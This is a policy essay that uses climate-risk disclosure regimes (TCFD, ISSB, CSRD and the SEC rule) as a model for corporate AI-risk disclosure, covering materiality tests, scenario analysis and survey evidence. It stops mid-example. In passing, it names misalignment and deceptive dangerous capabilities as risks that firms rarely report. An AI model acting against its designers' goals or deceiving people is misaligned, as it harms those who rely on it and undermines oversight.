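# Climate-risk disclosure regimes as a precedent for AI risk disclosure

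## The climate disclosure regimes and the case for copying them

A disclosure regime is a set of rules or recommendations on what companies report, to whom and how often. Securities law has long required listed companies to publish their accounts and describe the main risks to their business. Since 2015, regulators and standard-setters have tried to extend that reporting to climate change, so that investors can see a company's climate risk and price it. Their work has produced a voluntary template, a set of international standards, a European law and an American rule that never took effect. Researchers now propose similar reporting for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and some use the climate regimes as their model.

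### What risk disclosure is for

Managers know more about their company than the people who finance it, and disclosure should narrow that gap. Suppose two manufacturers would each be worth $100 million if nothing went wrong. One has its only plant on a flood plain, with a one-in-ten chance of a flood that would destroy half the company's value. Investors who knew this would pay about $95 million for it. Investors who know only that one of the two is exposed will pay about $97.5 million for either. The exposed company then raises money too cheaply, the safe one pays too much for it, and building a flood wall wouldn't raise the exposed company's share price. Once both companies report where their plants are, investors can value them separately, and a wall that costs less than $5 million pays for itself.

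The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which wrote the voluntary template, gave much the same reason for its work. The TCFD's last status report, the *2023 Status Report*, says that transparency in pricing risk supports informed and efficient decisions about where capital goes. Lenders and insurance underwriters need the information as much as shareholders do.

Shareholders also elect directors and can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. A vote on a climate plan means little if the voters do not know what the company stands to lose. Such proposals have no legal force, but *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) reported that companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. The article covered a move by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to restrict these proposals.

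A disclosure rule may be unnecessary if companies with little to hide report voluntarily and investors treat silence as bad news, but this works only where silence is rare. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest companies publish about AI risk, and found so little that an outsider cannot tell a company that manages its risks well but does not report it from one that does not manage them at all. Companies that do report gain little credit and may attract criticism. A report also does not prove good management, since a company can name a risk and do nothing about it.

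Climate investors have complained of a similar shortage. Asset managers and asset owners surveyed by the TCFD in 2022 named insufficient information from the companies they invest in as the main obstacle to their own climate reporting. These respondents were not a cross-section of investors, since 93 per cent had adopted the TCFD's recommendations or planned to. But public pension managers made the same point to the SEC in the summer of 2026, saying that a reporting duty yields valuable information that is not always available otherwise (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

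### Why climate strained the idea

The flood-plain example is an easy case because the loss would fall on the company that runs the risk, it could come next year, and the company can estimate the odds from old flood records. Climate change is harder in all three respects.

The worst effects of climate change are decades away, which is further ahead than most managers plan and longer than many shareholders hold their shares. The harm also reaches most of the economy, so a pension fund with shares in the whole market cannot escape it by selling a few exposed companies. Much of the harm falls on people who own no part of the business that caused it. Emissions from a coal-fired power station damage farms and coastlines elsewhere, and the power company's share price can accurately reflect its prospects without reflecting that damage.

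Past losses are a poor guide as well. The TCFD reported that insured losses from natural disasters had averaged more than $110 billion a year since 2017, compared with $52 billion a year over the previous five years. Some of that increase reflects more expensive property and more building in places exposed to disasters. Still, an insurer that had extrapolated from the earlier years would have expected less than half of the later losses. For this reason, the climate regimes ask companies for scenario analysis, which describes how the business would fare under several specified futures without assigning them probabilities.

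Climate reporting divides the risks to a company into physical and transition risks. Physical risks are direct effects of the climate, such as a flood that closes a factory, a drought that cuts off a raw material, or smoke that makes outdoor work unsafe. Transition risks come from society's response to climate change, through changes in law, technology, markets and reputation. *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy* (Dewey, 2026) found both kinds in most of the roughly 145 reports that companies had filed voluntarily in California. The transition risks that companies listed included decarbonisation rules, more expensive energy and water, changing insurance conditions, and reputational damage from missing their own climate goals.

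A heavy carbon tax raises transition risk now but lowers physical risk later. Emissions harm outsiders, but they also expose the company to transition risk, because a heavy emitter has more to lose from such a tax. This is why investors ask for a company's emissions even if they care only about its own fortunes. Companies sort these emissions into Scope 1 (their direct emissions), Scope 2 (those from the energy they buy) and Scope 3 (those elsewhere in their supply chains and in the use of their products).

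### The four main regimes

**TCFD.** The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the task force in 2015 with members from industry and Michael Bloomberg as chair. In June 2017 the task force published recommendations built around 11 disclosures. The recommendations are not binding on their own, but by 2023 governments and regulators in 19 jurisdictions had adopted or proposed requirements in line with them. The Board disbanded the task force upon the release of its final report in October 2023 and transferred the monitoring of companies' progress to the ISSB.

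**ISSB.** The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries use, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021. In June 2023 the board issued two standards that build on the TCFD's template: IFRS S1 for sustainability risks in general and IFRS S2 for climate. They bind a company only if its country makes them mandatory. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted them by 22 July 2026, on a voluntary or mandatory basis, and 11 more that planned to. In May, Faber (2026), the board's chair, had given a figure of 42, which included jurisdictions that had only committed to adopting them. Countries have adopted the standards in different ways. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) reports that Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore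 adopted them unchanged, while China added that a company should also consider its effects on people and the planet. In June 2026 Brazil moved from mandatory reporting to "comply or explain", which lets a company decline to apply the standards if it gives its reasons.

The European Union passed the **Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD)** in December 2022. It requires large companies, including some non-EU companies with large European sales, to report on environmental, social and governance matters, including climate. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) specify what they must report. Unlike the ISSB standards, the directive applies double materiality: a company must report any matter that affects its finances or through which it significantly affects people or the environment. An amendment that took effect on 18 March 2026 limited the directive to companies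 with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the change into national law, according to a Council of the EU document. The EU published a revised and shorter ESRS on 21 September 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*.

**The SEC climate rule.** In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required public companies to describe their climate risks in their annual reports, and some large ones to report emissions. No company has ever had to comply, because the SEC suspended the rule that April while lawsuits proceeded. It stopped defending the rule in March 2025 and proposed rescinding it on 29 May 2026 (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026). Public comments were due by 3 August (Debevoise, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules*, 2026), and the SEC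 had not made a final decision by early December.

| Regime | Legal force | Whose interests decide what to report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD recommendations (2017) | Voluntary, unless a country writes them into law | Investors, lenders, insurers | Task force disbanded; template survives in the ISSB standards |
| ISSB standards (2023) | Depends on each country | Investors and lenders | Spreading, with local changes |
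| CSRD (2022) | Mandatory for large companies | Investors, and the people a company affects | In force for far fewer companies |
| SEC climate rule (2024) | Would have bound US public companies | Investors | Never applied; rescission pending |

### The argument from climate to AI

Saeri and colleagues, of MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, argue that this history is a path AI can follow, and they divide it into four stages.

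At first, companies reported on climate in whatever format and vocabulary they liked. Researchers and intermediary organisations then collected the reports and measured their contents, which showed where disclosure was strong and where it had gaps. The TCFD supplied a common framework in 2017. Once companies used the same terms, researchers could track them over time, and regulators had a text to turn into standards. Mandates came last and, on this account, changed what companies did. Saeri and colleagues cite a British rule requiring listed companies to report emissions, after which those companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers.

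This sequence is a case for policy only if each stage helped bring about the next. Otherwise, AI regulators could skip the early stages, or go through them without reaching the later ones. The TCFD offers some evidence for the middle of the sequence. Before it began, companies complained about the cost of answering several frameworks at once, and investors said they could not compare the answers. The task force drew on the existing frameworks to write a single one, and believes this brought them closer together. That is its assessment of its own work, and it added that its experience could be useful to similar initiatives.

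The next premise is that AI is at the start of the same path. Saeri and colleagues gathered 539 documents from their 200 companies, mostly in early 2026, and checked them against a list of 24 AI risks. They counted any public statement that recognised a risk, whether or not the company described a response. They estimate that 62 per cent of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks (95 per cent confidence interval: 54 to 70 per cent). The disclosures they found were scattered across annual reports, ethics principles, governance documents and websites. The sample excludes unlisted businesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models).

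Saeri and colleagues think no existing AI scheme plays the role that the TCFD played for climate. The closest is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched in 2025. It concentrates on organisations that develop or deploy AI, and nobody verifies the answers. The EU's AI Act requires notices to users and technical files for regulators, but it doesn't require a public account of the AI risks that a company faces or creates. Saeri and colleagues present their own survey as the measurement that has to come before a common framework.

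A year earlier the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, had found similar disorder in a smaller set of more formal documents. Its *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) examined the financial, sustainability and AI reports of 25 large technology companies and 25 large companies from other industries. Of the 50, 80 per cent mentioned the risk of security breaches, data loss or system failure, 30 per cent mentioned harm to the environment from AI, and 6 per cent mentioned AI's effects on national or global security. These figures count any mention of a topic. Companies often listed bias, privacy or accuracy as risks without indicating likelihood, severity or trend, and almost everything they wrote about effects on people and society lacked numbers.

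The last premise is that AI resembles climate closely enough for the same treatment to work. Saeri and colleagues point to difficulties that the two share. Many AI risks have not yet materialised, so there are no base rates, and the systems change so fast that past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. Companies left to choose what to disclose report threats to their own finances and neglect those to markets, institutions and the public. To rank the risks, the study relied on 272 experts, who rated each one for the years 2025 to 2030, a far shorter horizon than that of climate reporting. Saeri and colleagues also borrow from the design of climate reporting. Companies would report on a small common core of risks, with additions by sector, as in IFRS S2, and by their role in the AI supply chain, by analogy with the three scopes of emissions.

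An older proposal would have put AI directly into the climate and sustainability standards. *AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, in the summer when the ISSB issued its first standards, treats AI as a subject for environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting. Proponents of ESG hold that risks once classed as non-financial are "pre-financial", meaning that they eventually affect a company's accounts. Witzel and Bhargava applied this idea to AI, looked for AI risks that the existing industry standards missed, and suggested disclosures to fill the gaps. They considered only risks that matter to the company's own finances, not the company's effects on society.

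The Partnership on AI makes a similar proposal but wants reports to cover both kinds of effect. It argues that the sustainability standards have already been tested for years, and that companies need a method for finding their material AI risks, then guidance on how to report them. A little of this work has begun. According to S&P Global, ISSB staff advised the board in July 2026 to do more work on its industry standards for technology and communications, partly because of AI.

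The following sections test these premises. Whether a common framework produces comparable reports depends on the risks it covers, the questions it includes and the measures it uses. Whether voluntary reporting can become a lasting mandate depends on how many companies volunteer, whether US securities law or state law can support the mandate, and how many companies it burdens. Showing that mandates changed companies' conduct requires accurate reports and studies that can separate the effect of reporting from other influences. How closely AI resembles climate matters for each premise, most of all for frontier developers, whose models can change several times between annual reports.

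## Deciding which risks must be reported

If companies had to report every AI risk, they would produce long lists with little useful information. Regulators therefore limit the duty to material risks, meaning those important enough to report, and how they define "material" determines whose interests count.

### The tests

The American test comes from a dispute over a takeover. TSC Industries and its largest shareholder, National Industries, asked TSC's other shareholders to approve a sale of the company to National. One of them complained that the voting papers left out facts about National's influence over TSC. An appeals court had treated as material any fact that a shareholder "might" consider important. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a stricter test in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). An omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that "a reasonable shareholder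 would consider it important in deciding how to vote", meaning that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court worried that managers who feared liability for every omission would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to uncertain events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, and then merged. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability and its "anticipated magnitude", weighed against the company's activity as a whole. It agreed with an earlier judge that a merger that ends a small company's existence can be material even while the talks will probably fail. The Court described magnitude as the size of the event "to the issuer",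 the company whose shares are traded. It set no numerical threshold and did not rule on other kinds of uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts.

Both cases concerned statements that companies had already made. The duty to report risks in the first place comes from the SEC's rules for the 10-K, the annual report that US public companies must file.

The ISSB's definition of material information, in IFRS S1, is close to the American one. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the primary users of a company's financial reports. The Partnership on AI explains that these users are investors, lenders and other creditors, who care about things like cash flow and the cost of capital. Both definitions therefore describe financial materiality.

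The CSRD's double materiality combines that test with impact materiality, which concerns a company's effects on people and the environment. *ESRS 1* (2026), drafted by EFRAG, the body that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, requires companies to report under both. According to Ciferi's *ESRS IRO assessment guide*, companies judge harm that has already happened by its severity, which depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how widespread it is) and irremediability (how hard it is to reverse). For harm that has not yet happened, they also consider likelihood.

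### One risk under each test

A hypothetical AI developer is worth $50 billion and has no debt. Each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that one of its systems causes $1 trillion of harm in total, including the loss of the company itself. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is 0.5 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion a year. Society's expected loss is 0.5 per cent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year. An investor who considers only this company's value therefore has no financial stake in 95 per cent of the expected harm.

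Under the American test, the developer weighs a small probability against the largest loss it can suffer. A 0.5 per cent annual chance of losing everything comes to about 5 per cent over ten years, and a court could well find that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The developer would then have to report that its systems could cause an accident large enough to bankrupt it, but it would not have to describe the other $950 billion of harm. If the total harm rose to $10 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss would still be $0.25 billion, and the developer might not have to change its report.

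The ISSB's test gives nearly the same result. Its primary users include lenders, so if the developer also owed $10 billion, the most these users could lose would rise to $60 billion and their expected loss to $0.3 billion.

Under double materiality, the developer would report the threat of bankruptcy and also who else would suffer, how badly, and whether anyone could repair the damage. It would therefore have to report something different if the event were ten times as large.

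Whether a company must report a severe but unlikely risk can depend on how it scores likelihood. Strabag, a construction group, describes its method in *Impacts, risks and opportunities*. It adds up scores for scale, scope and remediability, multiplies the sum by likelihood, and converts the result to a five-point scale with a threshold of 3. Likelihood has three levels, the lowest of which is "unlikely". If that level carried a weight of one third, an event with the worst possible scores for scale, scope and remediability would reach only 1.7 out of 5, and the company could leave it out. Strabag puts severity ahead of likelihood where human rights are at stake, which would presumably cover an accident that killed many people but might not cover a purely economic disaster. A regulator that used this test for AI would have to tell companies how to treat very unlikely catastrophes.

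The choice of test also affects what investors do with the report. A flood wall can pay for itself when the company bears the whole loss from a flood, but in this example the company bears only a twentieth of the loss from the accident. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved the odds of the accident would spare society $2.5 billion a year in expected harm, but shareholders only $0.125 billion. Even with a perfectly accurate report, shareholders would have a financial reason to vote against the safeguard.

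### An investor who owns the whole market

Many shareholders consider how one company affects their other investments. A large pension fund or index fund owns shares in almost every listed business, so an accident at the developer would also reduce the value of its other holdings.

If other listed companies bore half of the remaining $950 billion, investors who own the whole market would together lose $525 billion. Their expected loss would be about $2.6 billion a year, more than ten times the figure for the developer's shares alone. The safeguard would save them $1.3 billion a year. They also own the developer, so they would pay the $1 billion, but they would still gain overall.

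| Test | Expected yearly loss in view | Share of total harm | What the developer would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reasonable investor | $0.25 billion | 5% | An accident could bankrupt the company |
| ISSB, company without debt | $0.25 billion | 5% | The same |
| Investor test, read for an owner of the whole market | $2.6 billion | 53% | Also the damage to other listed companies |
| Double materiality | Up to $5 billion | Up to 100% | Also the harm to people and the environment |

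Under this argument, a regulator could require companies to report much of the harm they might cause to others while keeping investors as the intended readers. But the existing tests do not clearly support it. *Basic* measures magnitude by the effect on the issuer, and the ISSB standards concern the reporting company's prospects. *TSC* leaves more room because it is about shareholder voting. A fund voting on a safety proposal could reasonably care what an accident would do to its other holdings.

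The result also depends on who bears the harm. If other listed companies bore less than about 37 per cent of the outside harm, the safeguard would again cost whole-market investors more than it saved them. The companies' share could easily be lower than that in an accident that killed many people but left most businesses intact. Whole-market investors also gain when AI raises profits elsewhere in their portfolios, which may make them favour faster development. And they may not hold enough votes to decide anything at a founder-controlled company.

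### The case for each test

The main advantage of an investor test is that the company writes for one kind of reader and measures risk in one unit, money. Managers already estimate losses in money, and auditors can compare those estimates with the accounts. The test also has half a century of American case law behind it, and a false or incomplete 10-K can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. A regulator whose powers come from securities law is legally safer using a test that courts already apply, and the SEC's statutory argument for withdrawing its climate rule relies partly on materiality.

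The investor test still requires judgement. In *Basic*, the company argued that merger talks should become material only once the parties had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected this rule because a rule that is easy to apply can still leave out information that investors need. An AI developer would have to make the same kind of judgement with much weaker evidence about how likely a risk is to materialise.

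The case for double materiality is that the other $950 billion in the example is real damage. People who live with a risk have a claim to know about it whether or not they own shares, and so do the governments that may have to regulate it or pay for the damage. The test is harder to apply because a company must compare unlike harms, such as lost privacy and lost lives, with no common unit. It is harder to audit because the scores for scale and irremediability are based on opinion. The assessment can also be expensive.

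The European Commission revised the ESRS in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), responding to a worry that assurance providers were inadvertently pushing companies to report unnecessary information and to spend too much on deciding what was material. Companies did not have to report immaterial information under the old standards, and under the new ones they "shall not" report it, with a few exceptions. They may also assess materiality from the top down, so they generally need not assess every impact separately. They must use the revised standards from the 2027 financial year and may use them a year earlier. The revision makes the materiality test easier to apply but, as EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026) confirms, keeps double materiality.

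The ESRS have no separate standard on AI, and a company that works from a list of familiar topics could overlook AI. EFRAG's text partly addresses this, since a company must add its own disclosure if it finds a material topic missing from the standards. The revised standards also let companies omit information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position. An AI developer could try to use that exemption to withhold information about the weaknesses of an unreleased model, which outsiders may have most reason to know about.

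### When harm to outsiders becomes a cost to the company

Supporters of an investor test can reply, as proponents of ESG do, that harm to outsiders eventually affects the company's finances through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and new regulation. The Partnership on AI also makes this connection. It found that many financial reports mentioned AI's effects on people, and many sustainability reports promoted AI's value to the business.

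The reply works well for harms that the law makes the company pay for and that the company can afford. If a biased hiring system costs rejected applicants $200 million and a court awards them the full sum, the investors' loss equals the applicants' loss. An investor test would then capture the harm about as well as an impact test, and in a unit that auditors understand.

Liability would leave most of the harm from the $1 trillion accident out of the developer's accounts. The example already assumes that the developer loses everything, and 95 per cent of the harm still falls on others. Compulsory insurance would help, because the premium would bring some of the expected harm into the accounts each year, but only up to the limit of the policy. Liability also leaves out harm from smaller accidents when nobody can prove which company caused it, when the law gives the victims no claim, or when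 the company pays damages only after today's shareholders have sold their shares.

Regulation can do more than liability because it can charge the company before anything goes wrong. A levy of $4.75 billion a year on the developer would equal the expected harm to outsiders, and any investor would want to know about it. But a government can set such a levy only if it already knows about the risk. If companies must report harm to outsiders only once the law has made it expensive for them, their reports cannot help lawmakers find harms the law has missed.

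American filings discuss the legal costs of AI's harms at greater length than the harms themselves. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) read the AI passages in the 10-Ks of 50 companies. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks such as compliance costs and lawsuits, 8 on competition, and 5 on risks to society such as fraud, bias and unreliable systems. One investment company warned that the EU's AI Act could bring compliance burdens and penalties, which tells a reader very little about the harm the Act is meant to prevent.

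### Which AI risks companies name

Saeri and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what companies choose to report. They compared the risks that companies acknowledged with their expert panel's estimates of how much harm each risk would do by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, defined by thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

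Companies did not focus on the risks that the experts considered most severe. Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, more than any other risk. Only 4 acknowledged dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or hacking that could enable mass harm. None acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control AI, or a race between developers at the expense of safety. The experts placed all three among the five most severe risks. Across the whole list, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between severity and acknowledgement (Spearman's rho = −0.16, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

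Weapons and cyberattacks may not be a true exception, although the experts rated them as severe and 35 of the 100 companies acknowledged them. The category ranges from malware to biological weapons, and a company can be counted for warning that hackers may use AI against its own network. An investor test would cover that risk anyway, because it threatens the company.

The contrast is sharpest among the companies that build general-purpose AI. Of the 13 such companies among the largest 100, 11 (85 per cent) acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 2 (15 per cent) acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. With so few companies, one more acknowledging misalignment would have raised that figure to 23 per cent. The study also left out model cards, the documents in which developers describe individual models, so a developer that discussed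 misalignment only there would be counted as not acknowledging it.

The probability that a company acknowledged a risk rose by 7.4 percentage points with each one-point increase in its sector's vulnerability to that risk, on a five-point scale. Even so, companies in sectors that the experts judged extremely vulnerable failed to acknowledge the risk in 77 per cent of cases. The companies that the experts held most responsible for dealing with a risk appeared no more likely than others to mention it.

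Saeri and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with companies' self-interest. It also fits the argument about liability, because victims of a race between developers cannot sue, as victims of discrimination often can. But the study cannot show that investor-focused rules cause the omissions, because it did not compare companies under different materiality rules. It also covered far more than investor filings, so companies could have mentioned a severe risk without claiming that it was financially material, but they rarely did. Some omissions may be reasonable, since a food manufacturer, for example, has little to say about the concentration of power among AI developers.

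Investor filings alone are a closer test, and they have similar gaps. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing about dangerous capabilities, job losses or AI's environmental harm in the 50 filings they studied, although the sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They suggest that companies may leave out wider harms because the law requires them to report only risks that are material to the business or its investors. They add that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical weaknesses. The large technology companies in the sample often attributed risks to misuse by third parties and rarely to their own systems.

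Companies in Britain must describe their principal risks in a strategic report. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from these companies. In 2025, 27.4 per cent of reports mentioned a competitive or strategic risk from AI and 25.7 per cent a cybersecurity risk, while 8.5 per cent mentioned effects on workers and 2.7 per cent national security. The model's exact categories often differed from a human reader's, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the first two are much higher than the last two.

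The best available comparison is between reports that the same companies wrote for different readers. Among the 50 companies that the Partnership on AI examined, 82 per cent mentioned the risk of breaking technology laws or incurring liability in their financial reports, and 8 per cent did so in their sustainability reports. For AI's harm to the environment, the figures were 12 per cent and 24 per cent. The intended reader seems to affect what companies write. But effects on the workforce appeared equally often in both, at 18 per cent, and hardly any company mentioned global or national security in either, so the wider audience of sustainability reports did not by itself lead companies to report the gravest risks.

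A regulator can also make part of this choice for companies. Saeri and colleagues propose a common core of named risks, which would stop a company from leaving out one of them because its own shareholders have little to lose. Whoever drew up the list would still have to decide whether to choose risks for their threat to investors or to everyone else.

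## Writing the questions companies must answer

After a regulator decides which risks are material, it must decide what companies have to disclose about them. If a rule only requires companies to mention a risk, they can comply with a single sentence. The climate regimes tried to get more information by asking every company the same questions.

### The eleven climate questions

The TCFD grouped its 11 recommended disclosures under four headings. Under *governance*, a company describes its board's oversight of climate risks and opportunities, and management's role in assessing and managing them. Under *strategy*, it describes the risks and opportunities it has identified over the short, medium and long term, their impact on its business and financial planning, and how resilient its strategy is under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less. Under *risk management*,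 it describes how it identifies, assesses and manages climate risks, and how this work fits into its overall risk management. Under *metrics and targets*, it reports the metrics it uses, its greenhouse gas emissions, and its targets and progress towards them.

Companies can answer eight of the 11 items in words, which suits AI, where there are few agreed measures. But in climate reporting, companies disclosed the other three most often. The TCFD used software to check the reports of 1,365 large companies for the 2022 financial year. It found climate metrics in 71 per cent of reports, and emissions and targets in 66 per cent each. Nearly as many, 64 per cent, described board oversight, but only 44 per cent described management's role and 25 per cent explained how climate fitted into the company's overall risk management. The software checked whether relevant information was present, not how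 good it was.

### What IFRS S2 changed

IFRS S2 kept all 11 TCFD items and made most of them more specific, as the IFRS Foundation's *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023) shows item by item. For example, a company could answer the TCFD's governance question by writing that its board takes climate change seriously and discusses it regularly. The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) requires the company to identify the committee or person responsible and to explain how often they receive information, how they decide whether they have the right skills, and whether they weighed climate against other considerations in major transactions.

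The strategy questions became more specific too. A company must say where in its business and supply chain the risks are concentrated, and describe their current and future effects on its finances in both numbers and words. It may leave out the numbers if it cannot separate the effect of one risk from others, or if an estimate would be too uncertain to be useful. For future effects, it may also leave them out if it lacks the skills or resources to produce them. Whenever it leaves out numbers, it must explain why, name the lines in its accounts that the risk is likely to affect, and give a combined figure for several risks if that would be useful.

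An AI regime would need a similar exemption, and companies could probably use it for most severe AI risks. The duty to explain those risks would then matter more than the duty to quantify them. A developer that cannot estimate its losses from a serious accident can still say whether those losses would appear as legal costs, lost revenue or a write-down of its models.

The main addition was sector guidance. A company looking for climate risks must consider a list of topics for its industry, though it can conclude that a listed topic does not apply. It must also report industry-based metrics. Such lists take time to maintain. In March 2026, almost three years after issuing IFRS S2, the ISSB proposed changes to the last three of the 12 industry standards it had chosen to revise first, according to the AASB, Australia's accounting standard-setter. Those three cover agricultural products, meat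 and dairy, and electric utilities. AI guidance that took this long would be out of date by the time it was issued.

### How scenario analysis works

Companies usually rank risks by likelihood and impact. In the TCFD's *Guidance on Scenario Analysis for Non-Financial Companies* (2020), Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug maker that ranks risks this way, described the difficulty of fitting climate into its system. It was looking for ways to compare long-term climate risks with its other risks, and was experimenting with a separate urgency score.

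That ranking requires a likelihood, and there is no record from which to estimate the odds of a high carbon tax in 2035. The TCFD adds in its guidance that climate causes and effects interact in complicated ways, damage can accelerate suddenly, and consequences arrive long after the decisions that caused them. The TCFD chose scenario analysis because it doesn't require likelihoods, and the IFRS Foundation gives a similar reason for the resilience question in IFRS S2.

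A hypothetical cement maker shows the method. Each year it earns $200 million and emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it pays nothing for those emissions.

1. **Choose the futures.** The company picks plausible futures that differ in ways that matter to its business. In the first, governments act firmly and emitting a tonne costs $100 by 2035. In the second, a tonne costs only $10, but worse flooding closes a riverside plant for a month each year.
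2. **Trace the effects on the business.** The first future brings a carbon bill of $200 million, which wipes out the profit unless customers accept higher prices. The second costs $20 million in carbon charges and, say, $30 million in lost production, which leaves $150 million.
3. **State the resilience.** The company explains what it would do and whether it could afford to. A new kiln that halved emissions would bring annual profit in the first future back to $100 million, before the cost of the kiln. If the company cannot finance the kiln, it should say so.

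Investors can judge for themselves how likely each of the two futures is. They will ask about the kiln if they expect a high carbon price, or about the riverside plant if they don't.

IFRS S2 also requires the company to disclose its assumptions, the period it considered and its reasons for choosing those scenarios. The company may wait three to five years between full analyses, in line with its planning cycle, but must update its assessment of its resilience every year. A company with little exposure or experience may describe its scenarios in words alone.

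Scenario analysis is weakest at the first step, when a company chooses its scenarios. A cement maker worried about carbon prices could choose one scenario with a price of $10 a tonne and another with $20, and report that it is resilient in both. The TCFD limited this by asking for at least one scenario with warming of 2°C or less. IFRS S2 prescribes no scenario, because the relevant ones depend on what a company does and where. But it requires the company to say whether it used a scenario in line with the latest international climate agreement, so readers can at least see when it didn't.

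### Why few companies answered

Companies disclosed resilience less than any other item in every year covered by the TCFD's last review. The share of companies disclosing it rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2021 and 11 per cent in 2022. In 2022 it was 24 per cent in Europe and 6 per cent in North America. It was 9 per cent among banks and 5 per cent among technology and media companies, which are closest to AI and had the lowest share of the eight industries. The IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) still found that few companies explained how climate change would affect their business, strategy and financial plans.

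Some companies had done the analysis without publishing it. In a survey the TCFD reported in 2019, 110 of 198 companies (56 per cent) used scenarios to form their strategy. The TCFD's review of 1,126 companies' reports for 2018 found that only 9 per cent disclosed anything about resilience. The true gap is likely to be smaller, because companies that answer a survey about climate reporting are probably keener on it than most, but the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

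Difficulty accounts for part of it. In a later survey of more than 200 companies, nearly 90 per cent rated the resilience item somewhat or very difficult. Companies told the TCFD that they struggled to find scenarios relevant to their business, quantify the effects, and describe "resilience". They also worried about revealing confidential plans. A large company can manage the work, which the TCFD's guidance estimates often takes a handful of full-time staff three to nine months. I think the worry about disclosure matters more than the workload, because a company that answers honestly tells competitors and shareholders which future it could not survive, but the surveys do not settle this.

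An AI regulator should therefore expect few answers if it makes the scenario question optional. That question is the most important one for AI disclosure, because severe AI risks also lack usable probability estimates.

### Translating the questions for AI

The table takes the 11 climate items in order and gives an AI version of each.

| Climate question | AI counterpart | Does it transfer cleanly? |
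|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Which directors oversee AI risk, what they know about it, and how often they receive reports | Yes |
| Management's role | Which executive can delay or withdraw an AI system | Yes |
| Risks over the short, medium and long term | Which named AI risks the company faces, and when | Partly: the periods must be much shorter |
| Impact on business and planning | Which products and operations depend on AI, and what a failure would cost | Partly: dependence is easy to describe, cost is not |
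| Resilience under scenarios | How the company would fare if a supplier withdrew, a model failed or the law changed | Partly: the method transfers, but there are no standard scenarios |
| Identifying and assessing risks | Which tests, incident records and outside reviews the company uses | Yes |
| Managing risks | Which safeguard addresses which risk | Yes |
| Fit with overall risk management | Whether AI risks go through the same committees and limits as other risks | Yes |
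| Metrics | Figures such as serious incidents or the share of decisions made by AI | Poorly: few agreed definitions |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | None; a list of the AI systems a company builds, buys and sells comes closest | No |
| Targets and progress | Targets for reducing a named risk | Only where the company can measure the risk |

The climate questions about people and procedures transfer best to AI, while the three about metrics and targets, which companies answered most readily in their climate reports, transfer worst. AI reports could therefore easily contain a lot about committees and little about risk.

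Scenario analysis is an intermediate case. A company studying climate can start from free scenarios published by recognised bodies, which IFRS S2 treats as available to everyone without undue cost. No scenarios for AI have comparable standing, so a regulator would have to write or commission them.

The template also inherits the investor test, so its resilience question covers only whether the company would cope. A regime based on double materiality would need a second question for each scenario, about who else would be harmed and what the company would do for them.

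### Two answers to the same question

Suppose a bank that relies on one AI supplier has to describe its resilience. It could write:

> The bank uses third-party AI services. Interruptions to these services, or changes in their quality, price or legal status, could harm the bank's operations, results and reputation. The bank maintains robust governance and continuity arrangements to manage these risks.

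This is boilerplate, meaning standard wording that would be equally true of any bank in any year. A usable answer might read:

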